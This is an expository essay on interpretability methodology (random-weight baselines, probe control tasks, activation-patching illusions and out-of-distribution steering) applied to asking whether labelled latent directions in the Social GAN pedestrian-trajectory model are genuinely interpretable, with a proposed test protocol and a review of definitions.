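In one experiment, probes on every layer of a trained BERT predicted a review's sentiment far better than guessing. But no layer's results were statistically distinguishable from those of 100 copies of the model with random weights. The words in a review carry much of its sentiment, and layers with random weights preserve that information.

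Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this baseline to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on activations from language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and from copies of those models with random weights. For 100 features from each autoencoder, a language model wrote a description of what activated the feature, then used it to judge whether other examples had the right words marked. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. Scores fell almost to chance when the researchers fed the trained model random noise instead of words, so the method does not give high scores to everything.

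However, most features in the random networks responded to one word or a few, while features in the later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high average score doesn't show that autoencoders find something extra in trained models, not that autoencoders find nothing extra there.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing the model's output, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained ones. But one of the three restricted versions only had to keep each direction at a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, so a learned component could make up as much as 0.6 of the direction's length. *Are Sparse Autoencoder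 Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) used a fully random projection, which scored well below a trained autoencoder on all six benchmarks. It still reached 0.744 on one probing benchmark, which a reader might take for partial success without knowing that the projection was random.

In a more convincing experiment, Korznikov and colleagues tested four types of autoencoder on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two settings, all four types explained 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. An autoencoder can therefore rebuild activations fairly well from directions other than those that produced them.

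Some findings do hold up when compared with an untrained baseline. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for features in three language models and in untrained copies of them. Two of the copies had none of the 175 features sought, and the third had 11. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) suggests also checking whether features reappear after retraining the autoencoder with a different random seed. Features from a random network could get high scores for their descriptions, but they didn't reappear.

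An untrained trajectory generator would probably have a direction that looks like speed. A network with small random weights responds almost linearly to its input, so a step in the noise would push every predicted path in the same compass direction. Suppose the push is 0.3 metres per second to the east, and everyone walks at 1.2 metres per second. A person walking east speeds up to 1.5, a person walking west slows to 0.9, and a person walking north turns right by 14 degrees with almost no change of speed. On a pavement where most people walk east, the push would raise the average speed, so the direction would appear to track speed.

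Social GAN predicts positions on a fixed map, so training may not remove a latent direction that pushes every path the same way across the map. Gupta and colleagues did not report whether their speed direction worked for people with different headings. Sorting the results by each person's original heading would reveal a push, because it would speed up people walking with it and slow those walking against it, while a true speed control would work for everyone.

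### Information that the generator ignores

A flexible probe can memorise its training examples instead of reading a factor from the latent vector. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, from a language model's activations. For the control task, they gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

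| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network is much better at memorising, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about the activations. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a task that can only be memorised. This sense of selectivity is unrelated to a direction's side effects.

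Trajectory datasets need a similar control because they often contain many overlapping recordings of the same person. A researcher could give each pedestrian a random speed label and train a probe to predict it in other recordings of that person. If the probe succeeded, it would be using the person's identity to predict the label. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used a related control, shuffling the real labels among activations from the same position in a language model's reasoning. All 50 probes at the layers used in its main analysis did better with the real labels, so they had learned more than the position. A GAN's noise doesn't need the random-label control if the program draws a new vector for every path, because the noise then contains no identity to memorise.

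The difference between the two tasks depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that activations can make random labels easier to learn, and Hewitt and Liang's results support this. For the same kind of linear probe, the difference was 26.0 points in one layer and 31.4 in the next, perhaps because the earlier layer makes individual words easier to recognise.

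Even a perfect control task can't show whether the generator uses the information. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives a clear example from GPT-2, a language model. One of its layers has 3,072 neurons, but the matrix that carries their activations onwards has only 768 outputs. At least 2,304 independent directions therefore have no effect on anything later in the network, but a probe can still find information in them. To learn whether the generator uses a direction, a researcher has to change the activations along it and measure how the output changes.

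### Changes that work by an unusual route

An intervention can mislead too. Makelov and colleagues showed that changing a direction can have exactly the expected effect even if the network normally computes its output another way. Their example is a network that copies its input. Suppose the input is a pedestrian's past speed $x$, and the network predicts that the pedestrian will keep to it:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x.$$

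The first hidden unit contains the speed but doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output, but it is always zero. Only the third carries the speed from input to output.

Activation patching is a common way to test a direction $v$. Run the network on two inputs, and replace the first run's activation along $v$ with the second run's:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\, v.$$

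The table shows the result of patching from a runner at 5 metres per second into a walker at 1.

| Direction replaced | New activations | Predicted speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Equal mix of first and second | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching either unit alone fails, but patching their mixture works perfectly. The first unit differs between walker and runner, and the patch carries that difference to the second unit, which then changes the output. The second unit never does this in ordinary use. A researcher who saw only the last row would conclude that the network stores speed in the mixture.

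To detect such cases, Makelov and colleagues split a direction into a part that the next layer can use and a part that it can't. If the usable part has little effect alone, they suspect an illusion. They tested this on GPT-2 with unfinished sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go shopping and John hands some milk to somebody. GPT-2 correctly completes this example with "Mary". They trained a direction to carry the order of the names, and measured how much patching it reduced the model's preference for the right name. In the layer with 3,072 neurons, patching the direction removed 46.7 per cent of the preference, but patching the usable part alone removed only 13.5 per cent. Patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the preference, so this layer doesn't seem to carry the order of the names. Patching a direction elsewhere in the model removed 140.7 per cent, which reverses the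 preference, and patching its usable part alone removed nearly as much.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and consider these directions facts about how networks represent information. They also consider the evidence weak, because the suspicious direction changed only 4.2 per cent of GPT-2's answers. A change in preference can look large without affecting behaviour. For example, lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the preference for it, but the model's answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had argued that partial effects matter because several parts of a network often contribute to one answer.

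Wu and colleagues also argue that the test would reject the third unit in the small network, although that unit clearly carries the speed. Patching only the unit's usable part gives a predicted speed of 1.8 instead of 5. But Makelov and colleagues' code rescales the usable part to length one, and the prediction is then 5. Rescaling therefore removes the discrepancy in this example, although Wu and colleagues write that it would make the discrepancy larger.

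Rescaling doesn't fix the test in this network, however, because the misleading mixture then also gives 5. The network has only one output and therefore only one usable direction, so both cases reduce to the same patch. Without rescaling, the mixture gives 2.6, which is closer to 5 than the third unit's 1.8. The small network therefore illustrates how the problem arises, but we can't use it to check whether the test detects the problem. The comparison in GPT-2 is more informative because that layer has 768 outputs.

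Both sides accept that a patch can produce the intended change through a pathway the network doesn't normally use. This hardly matters to an engineer who only wants the model to generate faster pedestrians, but it undermines the claim that the network represents speed along that direction.

This problem mostly doesn't affect Social GAN's noise. Standard Gaussian noise varies equally in every direction, so no direction is dormant. If we replace the value along one direction with the value from another draw, the result still follows the same distribution. The problem can still affect the rest of the decoder's first hidden state, which summarises the past.

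### Steps that leave familiar territory

In eight dimensions, the squared length of a standard Gaussian vector averages 8, so a typical length is $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8. About 95 per cent of draws have a length between 1.5 and 4.2, and only one in 570 is shorter than 1. Probability density is highest at the origin, but the region around it has so little volume that almost no draws land there. A traversal that starts at the origin therefore begins with a latent vector unlike nearly all those in training.

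Long steps cause the opposite problem. After a step of $\alpha$ from a random starting point, the squared length averages $8 + \alpha^2$. A step of 5 gives a typical length of 5.7, and only about one draw in 16,000 is that long. The generator will still produce a path, and that path will have a speed, but training has hardly tested the generator there. We can avoid this by setting the value along the direction instead of adding to it:

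$$z(t) = z_0 - (z_0 \cdot u)\,u + t\,u, \qquad -2 \le t \le 2.$$

Everything else in $z_0$ stays as drawn, and $t$ covers the range that contains 95 per cent of draws.

This is harder with hidden activations, because nobody knows their distribution in advance. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that three common kinds of intervention, including adding the difference between group averages, moved activations away from their natural distribution. In a small worked example, adding such a difference changed the network's decision as intended, but for one input it did so only by activating a unit that was inactive for every natural input. When they moved the altered activations back among the natural ones, the decision no longer changed. They stress that leaving the natural distribution can also be harmless,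 for instance if the difference has no effect on later layers.

Measuring the distance from the natural activations is a useful check, but the threshold has to suit the number of dimensions. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, divides the distance by the natural spread in each direction and by default flags values above 2. This rule would flag 86 per cent of ordinary Gaussian vectors in eight dimensions. A better threshold would be one that only a few per cent of natural activations exceed.

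### A test to run on Social GAN

Gupta and Johnson released trained models and code that accepts chosen noise, so anyone can run the following test without training a new model.

1. Choose one model and check in its stored settings how many noise values it uses and whether everyone in a scene shares them. Define speed as the distance walked over the twelve predicted steps divided by 4.8 seconds, and the turn as the angle between the last observed step and the last predicted one. Leave out people who are standing still.
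2. Use the dataset that the model was not trained on. Split it by time into a search half and a test half, and make sure that nobody appears in both.
3. In the search half, draw 100 noise vectors per scene and generate the paths. Subtract each person's average speed over the 100 paths, and fit a linear probe that predicts the remaining difference from the noise. Its weights give the candidate direction. If people have separate noise, vary one person's and keep the others' fixed.
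4. In the test half, set the value along this direction to −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and draw the rest of the noise afresh for each scene. Count the people whose speed rises at every step, and record the total change in speed, the largest reversal and the change in turn.
5. Group the results by the direction in which people were already walking. If those walking one way speed up and those walking the other way slow down, the direction is a push across the map.
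6. Repeat step 4 for every noise axis and for 99 random directions, reversing any that slow more people down than they speed up. Then repeat steps 3 and 4 on at least 20 copies of the model with random weights. With 20 copies, the smallest possible $p$ is 1/21, or just under 0.05.
7. Pick the scenes for the figure at random, and publish the failures with the successes.

A fair test, set in advance, would require that speed rises at every step for at least 95 per cent of people and that no random direction performs as well. If the direction passes but untrained copies of the model have equally good directions, an engineer could still use it to control speed, but the result would not be evidence that training created the direction.

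## How far does a labelled direction count as interpretability?

Suppose that a direction in Social GAN's noise passed this test, and that untrained copies of the model had none as good. An engineer could then fairly label it "speed". Whether the label makes the model interpretable depends on what the engineer wants to know. If the model predicts that a pedestrian will slow down, someone might want any of these:

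| What the label might provide | The question it would answer |
|---|---|
| A description | What other futures does the model allow for this pedestrian? |
| A control | How can I make the predicted pedestrian walk faster? |
| Evidence of representation | Does the model keep track of how fast this pedestrian has been walking? |
| A reason | Why does the model predict slowing down here and a steady pace elsewhere? |
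| An account of the computation | How does the network get from the observed positions to the slower path? |

A direction that passed the test would give a control and, for speed at least, a description, but not necessarily the other answers, such as a reason for the model's decisions. In the abstract of a thesis that explores Social GAN's latent code, Shin writes that the results help us understand "why exactly these algorithms make the decisions they do". That claim may be more plausible for the thesis's second model, in which an attention mechanism weighs the influence of neighbouring pedestrians.

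### What researchers mean by the word

Researchers who work on disentanglement have the most generous view of labelled dimensions. They assume people understand the factors that generated the data, such as the size and position of a shape, and count a latent dimension as interpretable if it matches one of them. A good argument for this is that if each of eight latent dimensions controls just one factor, a person only has to learn eight effects to predict the result of any combination. With five settings per dimension, there are 390,625 combinations, too many to learn one by one.

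Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, objected that papers called models interpretable without defining the word, and asked that every such claim "fix a specific definition". Lipton distinguished transparency, which means knowing how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which gives useful information about a model without showing how it works. A model can be transparent in three ways:

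- **Simulatability:** a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. Social GAN fails, since its decoder's LSTM alone performs about 74,000 multiplications to predict one twelve-step path.
- **Decomposability:** every input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning. A speed label helps a little, because it gives a meaning to part of one input.
- **Algorithmic transparency:** we understand the training procedure well enough to know, for example, that it leads to a unique solution. Social GAN's training comes with no such guarantee.

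A traversal is therefore mostly a post-hoc explanation. Lipton doesn't dismiss these, and notes that people's explanations of their own decisions are also post-hoc. But post-hoc explanations can mislead, so researchers should state what an explanation is for and show that it achieves this. Gupta and colleagues' stated aim was to gain insight into how the model generates diverse samples. Their figure shows what the samples look like, but not how the model generates them.

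*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability "to explain or to present in understandable terms to a ...", so the evidence for it should ultimately come from people. The best test has real users do their real task, and a cheaper one has ordinary people do a simplified task. Formal scores, such as those for disentanglement, are most appropriate once tests with people have validated them. Doshi-Velez and Kim list usability as a separate goal. Their example is a knob that adjusts the lighting in an image, and a slider that adjusts a trajectory's speed is the same sort of control.

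Mechanistic interpretability researchers want to explain how a model computes its outputs. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) require an explanation to be falsifiable and to trace causes through the network step by step, without gaps. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the model's too. The formula "Speed is 1.2 plus 0.3 times $z_1$" could match every speed that a generator produces and still omit the twelve decoder updates between $z_1$ and the output. A review from November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, likewise treats successful steering as evidence of causal influence, but not as a mechanistic explanation by itself.

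These positions conflict less than they seem to, because each fits a different row of the table. The mistake is to use evidence for one row to support a claim that belongs to another. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) avoids this mistake by reporting two abilities separately. Its model is controllable because users can steer its concepts, and interpretable because users can trace an output to the inputs, concepts and training examples associated with it.

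### Why the noise cannot supply a reason

The argument that a direction in Social GAN's noise can't explain a prediction has four premises:

1. The program draws $z$ from the same Gaussian distribution whatever the pedestrian and the neighbours have done.
2. So $z$ contains no information about the scene. Someone who saw only $z$ could not tell whether the way ahead was clear or blocked.
3. A reason for predicting a slowdown here must mention something that distinguishes this scene from those where the model predicts a steady pace.
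4. In the generator, only the observed past distinguishes one scene from another. It reaches the decoder through the encoder, the pooling module and the last observed position.

A noise direction can only sort the futures that are possible given the observed past, so the reason for a prediction lies in that past and in how the network processes it.

For example, suppose that the generator gives these speeds, in metres per second, on an open pavement and behind a slow group:

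$$v_{\text{open}} = 1.2 + 0.3\,z_1, \qquad v_{\text{behind}} = 0.8 + 0.1\,z_1.$$

Increasing $z_1$ raises the speed in both scenes, so the label "speed" is correct. If speeds below 0.9 metres per second count as slow, the pedestrian is slow on the open pavement when $z_1 < -1$, which happens in 16 per cent of draws, and behind the group when $z_1 < 1$, which happens in 84 per cent. The draws have the same distribution in both scenes, so the difference comes entirely from a change in the formula relating $z_1$ to speed, and the label doesn't explain why that formula changes.

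Two samples from the same scene can have different speeds because the program drew different random numbers for the noise. That difference is due to chance and has nothing to do with pedestrians.

The third premise is the most open to dispute. Someone could object that knowing the range of alternatives is a kind of understanding. If a traversal shows that a pedestrian might overtake or fall back but never stop, we learn something about the model that we would not learn from a single prediction. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression, and a direction that works in every scene replaces thousands of separate paths with a short rule.

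The objection is right that a reliable label gives some understanding of how the model's outputs vary, but the label doesn't explain why they vary that way. Two generators could produce the same range of futures in every recorded scene for different reasons. One might slow pedestrians down because there is a group ahead, and the other because they have reached a part of the map where groups usually gather. The two generators' traversals would look identical, but on a new street only the first would slow people down for the right reason. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this as a general difficulty with deep learning, where several plausible explanations may fit the same behaviour.

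An engineer has to change the scene to distinguish the two generators. If the engineer deletes the group from the input and keeps the noise $z$ fixed, any change in the path must come from the deletion. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, rank claims on three rungs: whether two things go together, whether changing one changes the other, and whether changing one would have changed the other in this particular case. They consider claims on the third rung largely unverifiable for language models without controlled supervision. Such claims are easier to check for a trajectory predictor, because the scene is a list of positions and anyone can delete a pedestrian from it. Each check explains only one prediction, so a general claim needs checks on many scenes.

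Gupta and colleagues' best evidence about why their model predicts a particular path comes from a different part of their paper. They constructed four artificial encounters and drew 300 samples for each from a model with pooling and one without. When two people walked towards each other, the model with pooling moved them to the right, and the one without predicted a collision. When a fast walker came up behind a slow one, only the model with pooling predicted a plausible way past. This is evidence that information about neighbours leads to the avoidance. Deleting a neighbour from a single model's input would give stronger evidence, because the two models were trained separately and could differ in other ways.

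Even a good reason for labelling a direction doesn't show how the model computes its output. The picture of the sample in which one person turns suddenly and another slows down would look the same whether the model pools information at every predicted step or only once. In Gupta and colleagues' equations, it pools at every step, which would let the second person's decoder react to the turn. But they write that the model pools only once. If so, the two movements fit together only because both depend on the same observed positions and perhaps on the same noise.

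### When the latent vector depends on the scene

The first premise is false for an encoder's code, but how much this helps depends on the model. A VAE trained on whole trajectories computes its code from a path, then reconstructs that path from the code. If the code indicates a slow path, that is because the input path was slow. The model is not predicting anything, so the label explains only how it stores the path.

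A conditional VAE with a prior network is more promising, because at prediction time the network computes a distribution for $z$ from the observed past. Suppose its mean along the speed direction is 0 on the open pavement and −1.5 behind the slow group. The direction then gives part of the reason for the slowing, since the group lowers the mean and the lower mean slows the predicted pedestrian. An engineer would still have to find out what in the observed past lowered the mean. If the model uses a fixed prior, as Cao and colleagues' PrefCVAE does, $z$ is independent of the past at prediction time and the original argument still applies.

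The model computes its prediction from the past through hidden activations, so they can carry a reason too. Showing that one does takes three experiments. In the first, adding the group to the scene should change the activation. In the second, changing the activation should slow the pedestrian. The third removes the group but holds the activation at the value it had when the group was there. If the pedestrian still slows down, the activation can carry the group's influence. Success in the first two experiments doesn't guarantee success in the third, and an activation can respond to the group without affecting the pedestrian's speed, or the reverse. In the driving planner that Gagvani and colleagues studied, a feature's response to a red light poorly predicted its effect on braking.

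The label can also be wrong about the activation's role. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) examined language models and found mismatches between automatic descriptions of features, the texts that activated them and the effects of steering with them. The descriptions usually name a topic, which doesn't show what the feature does to the output.

### Does the model represent speed?

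Engineers often say that a model "represents" speed when a probe can predict speed from the model's activations. The philosopher Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes a stricter standard with three criteria. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property.

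Social GAN's noise fails the first criterion for the pedestrian's past speed because the two are independent. It also fails for the real future speed, since the program draws $z$ without access to what the pedestrian will do. The noise does carry information about the *generated* speed, but only because it helps to set that speed. A draw also can't be wrong, even if it produces a slow walk and the real pedestrian runs, because it is a sample of one possible future and not a claim about which future will happen. A speed direction in the noise is therefore more like an instruction to the decoder than a record of the pedestrian's speed.

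Hidden activations can misrepresent the input. Suppose a pedestrian has walked at 1.4 metres per second, but the activations encode 1.6 and the predicted path is too long. Harding's test for misrepresentation is to change the encoded speed to 1.4 and check that the prediction improves. The test for use is to remove the information about speed and check that the prediction gets worse in a way that makes sense. If the predicted distance becomes less accurate, that is evidence that the model uses the information, but if the predicted path turns left instead, the change probably disturbed something else.

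Both tests require that information about other properties stay roughly the same. Harding suggests checking this by training several probes for each of those properties, because nobody knows how the later layers read the activations. Taş and Wagner's speed vector would have difficulty meeting this requirement because it points in nearly the same direction as their vectors for acceleration and type of road user.

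Philosophers disagree about the third criterion. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects it, along with Harding's view that representation is relative to a task. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds it redundant for deciding whether a model has beliefs. This dispute doesn't affect the verdict on Social GAN's noise, because the noise already fails the requirement to carry information about the pedestrian.

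Meeting all three criteria would still not give a direction a label that people understand. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) separates an internal representation's causal role from its meaning to people, because researchers may establish the role without knowing the meaning.

### Can people use the dimensions?

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested whether people understand a generator's latent dimensions. Each participant saw a starting output and a target output from the same generator, and used sliders, one per dimension, to try to make the first match the second. The screen updated immediately and showed how closely they matched. Ross and colleagues expected people who understood the dimensions to succeed more often and with less trial and error.

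The experiment used two datasets with five known factors each. One contained pictures of simple shapes, and the other curves made by adding a straight line to a wave. For each dataset, 15 people recruited online tried three generators: an ordinary autoencoder, a VAE, and a "ground-truth" model with one slider per factor. A match required 90 per cent agreement, and participants could skip a target after 30 seconds. The table compares participants' success with two disentanglement scores, DCI disentanglement and the mutual information gap (MIG).

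| Data | Model | DCI | MIG | Targets matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.03 | 15% |
| Shapes | VAE | 0.40 | 0.09 | 51% |
| Shapes | Ground truth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 75% |
| Curves | Autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.03 | 34% |
| Curves | VAE | 0.40 | 0.15 | 63% |
| Curves | Ground truth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 83% |

People did better with the models that had higher scores, which supports the disentanglement tradition. But the test was an easy one, with only three models per dataset, one of them perfect by design. The two VAEs had the same DCI disentanglement, yet people rated the one for shapes much harder, at over 6 on a seven-point scale compared with about 4 for the one for curves. One participant said in an interview that two of the shape model's sliders were confusing because they moved the shape diagonally. Alignment with the axes therefore matters more when a person moves the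 sliders than when a program does, because a program can easily move both at once.

Ross and colleagues also tried a more conventional task, in which people looked at examples of what one dimension did and guessed whether its value in a new output was low, medium or high. This task didn't reliably separate good models from bad. In one version with the curves, people were right 81 per cent of the time with the autoencoder and 65 per cent with the ground-truth model. Interviews suggested that they were matching pictures without trying to understand the dimension. They also did badly on circular factors, such as a shape's rotation, because the lowest and highest values look almost the same. A similar test of compass heading would have the same problem. A printed traversal shows much the same examples, so a reader who finds one clear may not have understood the dimension either.

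A further study with 105 people used handwritten digits, whose true factors are unknown, so disentanglement scores are unavailable. With five dimensions, people matched 38 per cent of targets using an autoencoder, 40 per cent using a VAE and 73 per cent using a model trained with labels to keep the digit's identity separate. The real gap between models may be larger, because Ross and colleagues excluded anyone who matched no targets. They kept only 42 per cent of participants for a ten-dimensional autoencoder, compared with 88 per cent for the ten-dimensional model with labels.

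Matching a target doesn't prove that someone understands the sliders. Ross and colleagues also asked ten students to think aloud while working with the digits. With the harder models, the students often moved one slider at a time and watched the agreement score, and one said this took so little thought that they could hold a conversation while doing it. The labels these students gave the sliders are stronger evidence of whether they understood them. On average, only a fifth of the students could label a given autoencoder dimension. For the model trained with labels, several students independently gave the same slider similar names, such as "rotate" and "skew", though nobody claimed to understand that model completely.

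This task would suit Social GAN. A participant could see one observed past and two generated futures, then adjust eight sliders to make the first future match the second. Testing the same person in a new scene would show whether the labels still apply there. Ross and colleagues warn that tens or hundreds of sliders may overwhelm people, so a model with 32 latent dimensions would be harder to test.

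Success would be evidence of a usable description and control, but not that people know the model's reasons, because none of the generators in the study received an observed past. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest a suitable test, in which people say what would have to change for the model to give a different prediction. For Social GAN, a participant might have to say which neighbour to remove so that a pedestrian no longer slows down. Practice with the noise sliders would help little with this.

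### Which uses need which answer?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the right level of detail in an explanation depends on what it is for. An engineer who generates test scenarios needs a control and a description of what it changes. To test whether a car brakes in time for a fast pedestrian, the engineer only needs the slider to produce fast pedestrians who move realistically. Because the engineer chose the speed, it doesn't matter why the generator would have predicted it.

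Planning a robot's movements among pedestrians is more demanding. Gupta and colleagues describe a prediction in which a person steps aside while a faster walker behind them keeps the same course and speed. They point out that real people have a limited field of view, while the model receives everyone's positions. A robot in the faster walker's place that relied on this prediction might drive straight on towards a pedestrian who hasn't noticed it and may not step aside.

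A left–right direction could help here by showing the planner that the pedestrian may also stay in the robot's way. But how much the planner should rely on the sidestep depends on why the model predicts it. If the sidestep disappears when the engineer deletes the faster walker and keeps the noise fixed, the prediction depends on someone the pedestrian may not have seen. Lipton gives a medical example of the same danger. A model learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true because they had received more aggressive treatment, so using the model to decide who needed treatment would have put them at risk.

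Doshi-Velez and Kim describe a range of questions about self-driving cars, from general curiosity to checks of specific situations, such as sensor inputs that make the car leave the road by 10 centimetres. An audit after a collision belongs at the specific end. Suppose a pedestrian stopped and the planner had not accounted for it. The auditor could first vary the noise to draw 1,000 futures from the same observed past. If 300 of them include a stop, a stop was among the model's predictions, and the planner may have drawn too few samples or ignored those that included one.

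If none of them does, relabelling the latent space won't help, and the auditor has to examine how the model handled past observations. Deleting or moving each neighbour in turn would show which observations affect the prediction. Finding the fault inside the network would then take experiments on the encoder, the pooling module and the decoder. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) argues that safety requires this kind of understanding of how a system works as a whole, which explanations of separate parts don't provide. An auditor deciding only whether to withdraw the model may be able to finish earlier, once it fails to predict a stop in enough similar scenes.
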